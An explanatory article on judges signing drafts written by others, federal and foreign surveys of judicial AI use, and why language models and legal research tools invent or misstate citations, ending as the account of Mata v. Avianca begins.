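The second review is poor evidence that the petitions were hopeless, though perhaps most were. Nathan Brown, who was serving 25 years for attempted rape, had complained that his lawyer never insisted on DNA testing. He received a one-sentence denial within about a week. On the second review, the court held that leaving out DNA evidence was trial strategy. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, then obtained a test of the victim's dress that identified another man. Brown had spent more than 16 years in prison. The court had also denied claims in at least four other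 cases that ended in exoneration.

Louie Schexnayder, the prisoner who filed the petition, asked the federal courts to consider his claims without deferring to either round of Louisiana rulings. They refused, and in *Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to take the case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor did not dissent, explaining in a separate statement that he had not raised the point clearly in the lower courts, but she wrote that the second review raised "serious due process concerns".

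### When does copying undo a judgment?

A party who suspects that a judge merely signed another person's work can argue that the ruling is wrong or that the judge did not really decide the case. American appeals courts concentrate on whether the ruling is wrong.

Their leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A schoolteacher sued a North Carolina city that had chosen a younger man over her as recreation director. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum in her favour, gave his main reasons, and asked her lawyer to write more detailed findings. The city's lawyers objected to the draft at length, and the judge then issued his own version. A federal appeals court disliked this procedure, so it examined the evidence with special care and reversed him.

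The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It criticised courts that adopt the winner's findings word for word, particularly when the findings are bare conclusions without references to the record. But adopted findings are still the judge's, and an appeals court may reject them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that the appeals judges, after considering all the evidence, firmly believe the trial judge made a mistake. If the evidence supports two plausible accounts, the trial judge's choice stands. Here the Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's "own considered conclusions", since he had set the framework, heard the objections and changed the draft considerably.

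That reasoning leaves an opening for cases where the circumstances suggest that the judge did not engage with the facts. Steiker and colleagues point to *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), in which the Supreme Court criticised a word-for-word adoption for that reason. In general, though, lower courts have taken *Anderson* to mean that copying does not justify stricter review. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said so almost immediately in *Matter of X-Cel, Inc*.

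Canadian appeal courts ask more directly whether the judge made the decision. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013). Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital and its staff. After a 30-day trial, Justice Joel Groves awarded them $4 million. He copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's closing argument, without attribution, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). He wrote 40 in his own words and mixed copied text with his own in the remaining seven. Two of the three judges on the provincial appeal court concluded that no reasonable observer could believe he had examined the case independently, and they ordered a new trial.

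The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. The law presumes that judges act with integrity and impartiality, and anyone who challenges a judgment on this ground needs strong evidence to the contrary. The test is whether a reasonable and informed person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

Copying alone did not meet that test because a judge's job is to decide correctly and explain the decision, not to be original. Judges have long borrowed from lawyers' arguments, and BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying* takes its title from the Court's discussion of the habit. A note crediting the family's lawyers would have been more candid, but it would not have shown whether Groves had thought about what he copied. There was some evidence that he had, since he did not accept all of the family's arguments and reached conclusions on some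 issues in his own words, according to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the case. The Court still said that wholesale copying was not "good practice", as the legal blog Double Aspect reported in *What They Said* (2013).

The Court then reviewed the findings for ordinary mistakes. It upheld the judgment against one doctor, for failing to obtain the mother's informed consent, and cleared the other defendants. The presumption therefore kept the judgment from being set aside as a whole, but the Court could still overturn individual findings that were wrong.

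### A judge who never considered the case

Neither approach reliably exposes a judge who signs without thinking. Under *Anderson*, appeal judges uphold an unread draft if the evidence reasonably supports it, and the drafter may have helped to produce that evidence, as the prosecutor apparently did in Medina's case. Under *Cojocaru*, appeal judges look for signs of independent thought, the clearest being disagreement with the borrowed text. But a judge who studies an excellent draft and accepts every word leaves no such sign, and a careless judge can appear independent by changing the title and rearranging the findings.

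The Louisiana rulings would have been even harder to challenge from their text, because a one-sentence denial contains no reasoning to compare with a source. The proof was in the minutes, the list of stock rulings and Peterson's letters, all of which the court held until he and Baker released copies.

Steiker and colleagues want federal judges to look at the circumstances as well as the text. Warning signs include signing too soon after the draft arrived, signing before the prisoner's draft arrived, leaving obvious errors in place, habitually adopting one side's findings, and private contact between the judge and the prosecutors. In one Harris County file, the researchers found a sticky note in which a prosecutor asked a clerk not to send up the proposed findings, since the prosecutor would give the judge a copy. These signs would reveal haste better than indifference, because a judge who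 left a draft unread for a month and then signed it might show none of them.

There are still good reasons to presume that judges do their work. Appeal judges can't question a trial judge about what he was thinking, and if suspicion were enough, almost any losing party could demand a new trial. In *Cojocaru*, a new trial would have meant repeating a 30-day trial more than a decade after the birth.

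### Why busy courts keep using proposed orders

Letting the winning side draft a judge's findings can reasonably be defended. In *S.E.C. v. Rogers* (1986), a federal appeals court observed that overburdened trial judges "often have to rely" on findings that the winner prepared. A judge without a law clerk may have no other way to produce a detailed decision. The winning lawyer already knows the exhibits and testimony, and full findings give the loser more to challenge than a one-line ruling would. When both sides submit drafts, as Texas law requires in death-penalty reviews, the judge can see where they disagree.

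These advantages depend on how the judge uses the draft. In *Anderson*, the judge decided before he asked for one, said what it should contain, let the other side challenge it and then rewrote it. Harris County judges often had not heard the evidence. They held a live hearing in only 25 confirmed instances out of the 191 contested sets. Careful editing can also come too late, as in *S.E.C. v. Rogers*, where the trial judge corrected the winner's findings almost three years after hearing the case. If nobody checks the citations, a proposed order can bring a lawyer's mistakes into the ruling, including, more recently, cases that an AI tool invented.

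A heavy workload is not always the explanation, either. When the Louisiana judges stopped reading prisoners' petitions, their court had the fewest cases of the state's five appeals courts. It had received 235 petitions from prisoners without lawyers in the previous year, compared with 1,031 at the court that covers New Orleans. Lack of time was a more plausible excuse in Harris County, but judges still have to check proposed findings, even though they don't have to write them. Comparing 105 findings with a trial record could take days, and the Texas appeals court generally accepted the findings whether or not anyone had made the comparison.

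## How many judges use AI, and for what?

Some judges now use AI to help compare draft rulings with trial records that run to thousands of pages. Nobody knows exactly how many, because American courts rarely require judges to report it. The best US figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey that Northwestern University researchers ran in December 2025 with a task force of the New York City Bar Association. Daniel Linna, who co-led the research, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that it was, to the team's knowledge, the first survey of a random sample of federal judges about AI.

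### The December 2025 survey

The researchers listed 1,738 active federal judges of four kinds: district judges, who run trials; magistrate judges, who handle many hearings and preliminary rulings for district judges; bankruptcy judges; and appeals judges. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire to 502 of these judges, chosen at random to include about 29% of each group, and received 112 replies.

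Of those 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The other users were evenly split between monthly and rare use. The most popular tool was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. Among bankruptcy judges, 32.2% used a tool weekly or daily, compared with 21.9% of magistrate judges and 13.9% of district judges.

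The researchers also asked what the judges used AI for. The 110 who answered could tick as many tasks as they liked:

| Task | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 8 | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 2 | 1.8% |
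| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Few of these judges, then, were signing text they had asked AI to draft. Many more had delegated some of their legal research. The two who ticked "make decisions" seem to have broken the convention that a judge never delegates the result, but they may have meant something minor. The researchers did not group the judges' comments by task, so it is unclear whether either judge explained that answer.

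The judges thought their staff used AI somewhat more than they themselves did, and 39.8% said others in chambers used it for legal research. One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. The tool's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so we can't infer how often any particular product invents cases, but errors like this are a reason a judge might want a rule about such tools.

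A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories are loose. One judge who encouraged AI use also had a firm policy against letting it write orders or opinions, while one who formally prohibited it still let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. The two chambers may have worked in much the same way.

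Of the judges, 45.5% said their court administration had provided no AI training, and 15.7% were not sure. About three-quarters of those who knew of training had attended it.

### How far to trust the figures

Of the 502 sampled judges, 22.3% responded. The true share of users in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if no nonrespondent had ever used a listed tool, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the researchers' margin of error of about nine percentage points either way covers only random sampling error, not differences between judges who replied and those who didn't. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, but users may also have stayed silent for fear of embarrassment, so the survey could overstate or understate use.

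Only six appeals judges replied, too few to generalize to the other 171. The researchers did not survey state judges, who are most of the judges in America and often have fewer staff. One researcher, Xavier Rodriguez, is a federal judge in Texas and a prominent advocate of AI in courts, but only the Northwestern team saw responses that could identify a judge.

The judges also seem to have disagreed about what counts as AI, which the researchers deliberately left undefined. While 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", only 38.4% said they never used any of the listed tools. The difference comes from 15 judges who reported using a tool, three of them every week, and then said they did not use AI. They may have thought of Westlaw's AI as ordinary search, or considered their own use too slight to mention.

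The figures for staff are even less reliable because they are based on what judges believed. When asked how their staff used AI, one judge answered "I don't know", and another was not certain that they used it at all. The researchers think judges are more likely to miss their clerks' AI use than to imagine it. If so, clerks may have put AI text into some drafts even though their judges sincerely told the researchers that nobody in chambers used AI. The 1.8% therefore measures only the drafting that judges themselves gave to AI, not how often AI text reaches a ruling.

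The judges' comments explain some of the caution. One judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Another, who handles 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, expected to miss invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. Overall, the judges were almost evenly divided between optimism and concern about AI's potential for the courts.

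### What early adopters say

*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), summarises one-hour interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states in October and November 2025. They ranged from trial judges to chief justices. The interviewers chose them because they were early adopters, so the interviews can help explain how judges use AI but not how many do. All 13 used generative AI, each in a different way. They said the main benefit was saving time, especially on repetitive or low-risk tasks, and some used it to make their drafts more readable or to summarise rulings for the public. All agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". We would expect judges to tell an interviewer this, and the interviews could not test whether an AI summary had ever changed a decision.

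Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, often uses AI to make case timelines and to summarise transcripts for settlement conferences, according to the ABA Journal. In technical cases she asks it what questions a judge should put to the parties. On the podcast Legal Regards, she described using AI to build internal research collections, including one of Social Security orders.

### How Xavier Rodriguez works

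Rodriguez has described his method in more detail than most. Much of it appears in the *Washington Post* report *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), and he has also published an account of his own experiments.

Before a hearing, he gives the court filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline of the case and a list of each side's claims. He says a law clerk would need half an hour to an hour to make the timeline. He may then ask the tool to suggest questions for the lawyers or to find weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument.

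A motion for summary judgment can come with volumes of testimony, and Rodriguez uploads all of it. In an age discrimination case, for example, he would ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He can then read those passages himself. He says he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes".

For long trials, Rodriguez has used software that answers questions from a fixed set of documents. In *Judging AI* (2025), he describes trying this after a trial over a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After the court's technology staff checked the security of a company called Merlin, his chambers uploaded the trial documents to its site. Merlin uses retrieval, meaning the AI first looks up relevant passages and then writes an answer from them, with links to the sources.

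Rodriguez compared Merlin with an intern by asking each for a summary of how curbside voting works. The intern covered one witness on one day of the trial. Merlin's summary took seconds and drew on several witnesses, but it also covered drive-through voting, a different procedure. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and thought it would have been more useful to paste into an opinion. He used Merlin's version to locate the evidence, clicking through to the transcript whenever the summary seemed to lack detail.

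He then tested whether Merlin could draft the ruling. He had already published his own findings, written in the traditional way, and he kept them out of the system. His first prompt asked for a full legal opinion on one claim, that a limit on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated free speech. Merlin returned 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law and even parties who had left the case. It applied the same legal standard as Rodriguez had, but he suspected it chose the plaintiffs' standard only because they had filed more briefs.

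Rodriguez's second prompt asked only for findings of fact, and it named the provision, the parties and the points to cover. This time Merlin produced ten pages with specific, accurate examples, such as a teachers' union that had replaced much of its canvassing with texts, letters and phone calls, and he was impressed. But the prompt also asked for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, which presupposed that it had. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build some of his judgments into the request. The test shows that a judge who knows the answer can get a useful draft of the supporting facts, but not that Merlin would have weighed the evidence fairly if he had left the question open. Merlin was also running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the failure of the first prompt is a poor guide to current tools.

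In that 2025 article, Rodriguez wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft any order he filed, and would not for the time being. By April 2026 his practice had changed, and he told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided the case and only in areas of law he knows especially well. Schlegel likewise recommends having AI prepare a first draft only after the court has settled its position.

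For the last step, checking, Rodriguez's chambers use Clearbrief, a Microsoft Word add-in that scores how well a cited case or exhibit supports each sentence. They run it on lawyers' briefs and on drafts of his opinions.

Deciding before drafting should protect the result from a persuasive AI draft. It gives less protection against errors in the earlier steps, because Rodriguez sees the timeline and the list of suspect statements before he decides. If the tool overlooks a damaging remark in a deposition, he will find it only if he or a clerk reads that deposition or a lawyer points it out. Nobody has independently studied how often the tool overlooks such remarks in his chambers.

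### Products for courts

Since the survey, more courts have started buying or testing software that writes rulings. Learned Hand, the company whose tool the Los Angeles court is testing, says that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use its software. Its tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000, according to the blog Abusive Discretion. The contract includes a plan to assess the tool for criminal, family and probate cases. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, told KFI AM 640 that the tool checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources.

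Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge in the trial, asks the tool for the controlling California authorities on a subject. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida state court that is testing AI on old and active cases, says that starting from an AI draft is always quicker than starting from nothing. Both told Wu that they use AI to help draft rulings. Only two of the 110 federal judges surveyed a few months earlier had reported doing so. The comparison suggests that the survey is a poor guide to state courts with drafting tools, but it doesn't prove that drafting has spread, since Wu was looking for judges who use AI.

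Federal courts may follow. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal judiciary. Rodriguez is working towards a generative AI tool for his district that other federal courts could adopt, according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*.

### Canada and Brazil

The Canadian evidence covers courts rather than individual judges. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) reports on a questionnaire that the magazine sent to 51 courts in April 2026. Only 21 replied, and three of those said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI. Most of the uses that courts described were not closely tied to deciding cases. The Federal Court's translators use AI on its decisions, and Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal publishes AI summaries of its rulings once the judge who chaired the panel approves them. In Québec, 22 Superior Court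 judges tried AI tools for several months but could not use them to draft rulings. Newfoundland and Labrador's Court of Appeal does not sanction any use by judges or clerks. The survey doesn't show how many Canadian judges use AI, because most courts did not reply and a court's answer may not match what each judge does.

Brazil has gone much further. By December 2025, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, had counted 82 court projects that use generative AI for texts, summaries and draft decisions (*Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário*, 2025). The Superior Court of Justice, one of Brazil's highest courts, has its own system, Logos, which prepares case reports and draft decisions. In November 2026 the court was planning to train its judges to use it (Bonin, *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*, 2026). By July, 94%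 of judicial bodies were using some kind of AI (Camargo, *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, 2026), though that figure doesn't measure how many judges in each one use it.

Much of AI's appeal to judges comes from their caseloads. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), Roberto Corcioli, a São Paulo judge, says he moved to a civil court in 2025 only because he was willing to use AI on its enormous, repetitive workload. He and his staff built AI into their routine, and he insists that they check everything.

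*Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that Brazilian judges' use of AI is rising sharply but only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it, according to the newest figures from the National Council of Justice. Disclosure to the parties is optional in Brazil. However, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) explains that court systems there must automatically log the use of generative AI in drafting judicial documents. Those logs could eventually provide a count of AI-assisted rulings that, unlike the American survey, doesn't depend on what judges remember or choose to admit.

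## How do an AI system's drafting errors differ from a clerk's?

A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, can cite a case that does not exist, whereas clerks normally find and read a case before citing it. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, says in the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* that she knows of no instance in which a judge or clerk invented a case or a quotation. Clerks and AI systems also share several kinds of mistake, some of which are harder to notice than an invented case or quotation.

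### How a model invents a case

Suppose the judge in the overtime suit asks a chatbot with no access to a legal database why a supervisor who mostly packs boxes is not a manager. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It begins with a statement of the law, which may well be correct. In legal writing a citation usually follows such a statement, so the model is likely to start one next. It supplies a surname, "v." and a company name that suits a warehouse dispute, then a volume number, a page, a court and a year, without looking anything up. If the case is famous, the training text repeated its citation many times, and the most likely continuation is the right one. If the case is obscure, many numbers are about equally likely, and any of them completes a properly formatted citation.

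Better training text alone would not cure this, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Spelling and citation format follow patterns, which a model can learn from examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, and neither does the page on which a case happens to begin. The researchers compared writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false, using a test set that is half true statements and half random falsehoods. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, when it has only learned to imitate a large body of text, they proved roughly that:

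error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact formula subtracts two terms. One is small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. If an arbitrary fact never appeared in that text, the model can only guess when sorting right statements of it from wrong ones, so it is wrong about half the time. The formula then implies that the model will be wrong almost every time it writes such a fact. It does nearly as badly on facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

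A few landmark cases are cited very often, while a vast number of rulings are hardly cited at all. Scientific papers are similar, and *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced computer science references almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Models seem to cite statutes, whose text appears in many places, more accurately than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes.

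A model could avoid inventing a case by answering that it has none. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another cause, which researchers found by examining the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer factual questions by default, and a signal for familiar names switches the refusal off. It answered questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers turned the signal on artificially, the model wrote that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also come on by mistake when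 a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person, as must be true of many party names in lawsuits.

Invented citations often contain real parts. ChatGPT made up *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which reached a New York court in the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*. *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* is a real but unrelated case, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that fake academic references often pair real authors with fictitious titles. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) discusses a citation whose volume and page were real but belonged to a different case.

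### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

The software that Rodriguez tried on his trial record uses retrieval, which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares to an open-book exam. The model can copy a case name and page number from a real document instead of assembling them from what it learned in training. This should make invented cases much rarer, but both the search and the writing can still go wrong.

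A search may return the wrong documents. Most systems look for similar wording or meaning, and a closely matching passage may come from another state or from a ruling that a higher court has reversed. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched "Luther", the plaintiff's surname, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short order. Sometimes no document answers the question, and the model then has only related documents to work from.

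The model may misread a document even when it is the right one. Judges spend much of an opinion describing arguments they then reject, and the tools sometimes mistook these for the ruling. Westlaw's tool cited a federal appeals decision to support the claim that a criminal statute was unconstitutional, but the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

### Six kinds of error

A real citation can fail in more ways than a fake one. According to the position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a source supports a legal claim only if the court, the date, the stage of the case and the source's current status all fit. The table adds two errors that involve no citation and pairs each kind of error with the nearest mistake a clerk would be likely to make. The last example is hypothetical.

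| Error | Example | Nearest mistake by a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Liu and colleagues describe a filing that cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which does not exist | Mistyping the volume or page of a real case |
| Invented quotation | They also describe a filing that quoted words missing from the real Supreme Court case it cited | Copying a phrase inaccurately |
| Unsupported citation | In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held | Trusting a brief's description of a case |
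| Outdated law | Lexis+ AI gave them an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 | Missing a recent decision |
| False fact about the record | The ABA Journal reports that a Mississippi federal judge withdrew an order describing parties and sworn statements that did not exist | Repeating a lawyer's slanted account |
| Omitted argument | A draft rejects the company's claim that the supervisor was a manager and ignores its second defence, that she sued too late | The same omission |

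Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker of AI errors involved a real authority cited for a point it did not support.

### What clerks get wrong

Scheindlin's experience is fairly good evidence that clerks do not invent cases, because the losing lawyer would normally look up an unfamiliar case, fail to find it and complain. It is much weaker evidence about the other errors in the table, which might go unnoticed for years. People have invented citations too. Liu and colleagues point to one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009, though they say such fabrications used to be rare.

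Typing mistakes are more ordinary than invented cases. The same researchers ran an AI checker on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and it found more than ten human citation errors. The rest of a mistyped citation is usually correct, so a reader can still find the case, which is impossible if the case was invented.

People also overlook things, especially when hurried. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles County Superior Court had ruled for the company because the defendant never responded. Of these, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. The court's research attorneys spend about four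 minutes on each case. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor missed things even with ample time. Their annual survey of state law takes more than six months to compile, but *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found that it left out five states with programmes that help unemployed people start businesses.

None of these people were clerks drafting opinions, and no comparable audit of clerks' drafts seems to exist, so we can't say whether clerks or AI tools make more mistakes overall. Clerks do have an advantage that error rates don't measure, because they can tell the judge which point gave them trouble, whereas a model may describe an invented case as confidently as a landmark one. Over a year, the judge also learns which clerk is careless with dates.

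### How often the tools err

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of legal research tools in spring 2024. They wrote or adapted 162 questions and copied another 40 from a bar exam course and an existing test of legal AI. They registered all 202 publicly before the main test so that they could not select only questions the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. People graded every answer, counting it as an error if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it.

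Westlaw's tool erred on 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, another product from Westlaw's owner, each erred on slightly more than 17%. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. One false sentence was enough to fail an answer, which put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis. These figures are now out of date, since LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers tested the first, and the Westlaw tool apparently ran on GPT-4.

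In later tests, general models invented far fewer citations than in 2023, but the rate did not fall steadily. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations in legal databases. About 25% of the citations from early models were false, compared with 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and number did not match, so the full error rate would be higher.

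These rates are per citation, and a ruling may contain many citations. If errors were independent, a draft with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of including at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and about 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document and cite less familiar ones, so there is more to check.

Tools that look up the law still make mistakes as well:

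- Afane and colleagues put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law to Westlaw's and Lexis's survey tools, which were 58% and 64% accurate. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. A specialised tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build scored 83%, or 92% after they corrected the official answers. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools.
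- Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on European data-protection law and a French-language civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or false claim, depending on the system and the body of law. On data-protection law, one GPT-5 system got only 1.5% of its claims wrong, but its answers made about 18 claims each, and a fifth of them contained an error.
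- A federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

Yet lawyers working without AI may do no better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions to ChatGPT, three legal AI products and a group of lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. All four products gave accurate answers about 80% of the time, so the specialised tools were about as accurate as ChatGPT, though their sources were better. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their scores, but they had fewer scores of zero. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders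 did not take part.

Demir tested how AI models respond when the right authority is missing. His questions came from a collection of passages in which a US court cites a case and states what it held. That statement is removed, and the model must choose it from five options. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar statement from another case, and added a sixth option, "none of these". On the ordinary questions, the best general model scored 88%. When the right answer was missing, the six general models chose a wrong statement between 38% and 86% of the time. They were cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones would probably do better. The most cautious specialised model chose wrongly 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of the questions that had a right answer.

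None of these tests covers the strongest models on sale in late 2026, so those models' error rates on legal work are uncertain. The available evidence suggests that a judge using a good recent tool will see few invented cases but some answers that misstate real ones.

### Why a careful reader misses them

Experienced readers judge a draft partly by its style and form. A nervous clerk's weak paragraph may contain a vague sentence or a misformatted citation, but AI prose is usually fluent and its citations well formed. Legal databases also relied on form at first. According to the UNC Law Library, when the judge in *Mata* attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text with working links, some of which led to other fake cases. They removed it within days.

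A true statement with a false source is harder to spot. A judge who has decided many overtime cases will recognise the rule as correct and have little reason to open the cited case. The parties may never notice either. But a later court that relies on the citation could be misled, and a judge who does not know the area cannot tell this error from a false rule. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw and Lexis tools produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that do not support it. Magesh and colleagues found Westlaw's tool stating rules from overruled cases without giving the reader a citation to check, perhaps because the software suppressed citations to bad law.

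Readers may also check a draft too little because a machine wrote it, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether the user has to answer for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own work found much weaker effects or none. These results are encouraging for judges, although a crowded docket gives a judge a reason to hurry.

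In the experiment closest to court work, Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt cases with or without an AI assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. The assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted supporting passages from the filings. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate overall and about a quarter faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

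The students were new to the work and had more than twice as long per case as the court's own staff. They were also checking facts against a quoted passage, which takes seconds, while checking a legal citation can mean reading a whole opinion. We expect over-reliance to grow as checking gets slower, but the experiment did not test this.

Encountering fake citations may make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. However, self-ratings may be inaccurate, and careful students may find more fakes because they check more.

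Omissions are hard to catch, even for a careful checker. Someone who opens every citation in a draft will find the invented cases and, with patience, the ones that don't support the draft's claims. But a draft that leaves out the company's defence has no citation for it, so the checker can find the omission only by going back to the brief.

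## What does the record of sanctions over invented citations show?

Lawyers delegate drafting too, and American courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, signers, including people who represent themselves, certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Good faith does not excuse a breach, because the judge asks what a reasonable person would have checked. The judge may punish a breach with a sanction such as a fine or removal from the case. Judges can also punish abuse of the courts without relying on a particular rule, but they normally have to find bad faith first.

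### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not appear in the federal court hearing the case, so he wrote the response and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. Schwartz researched it with ChatGPT. LoDuca checked the draft for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited.

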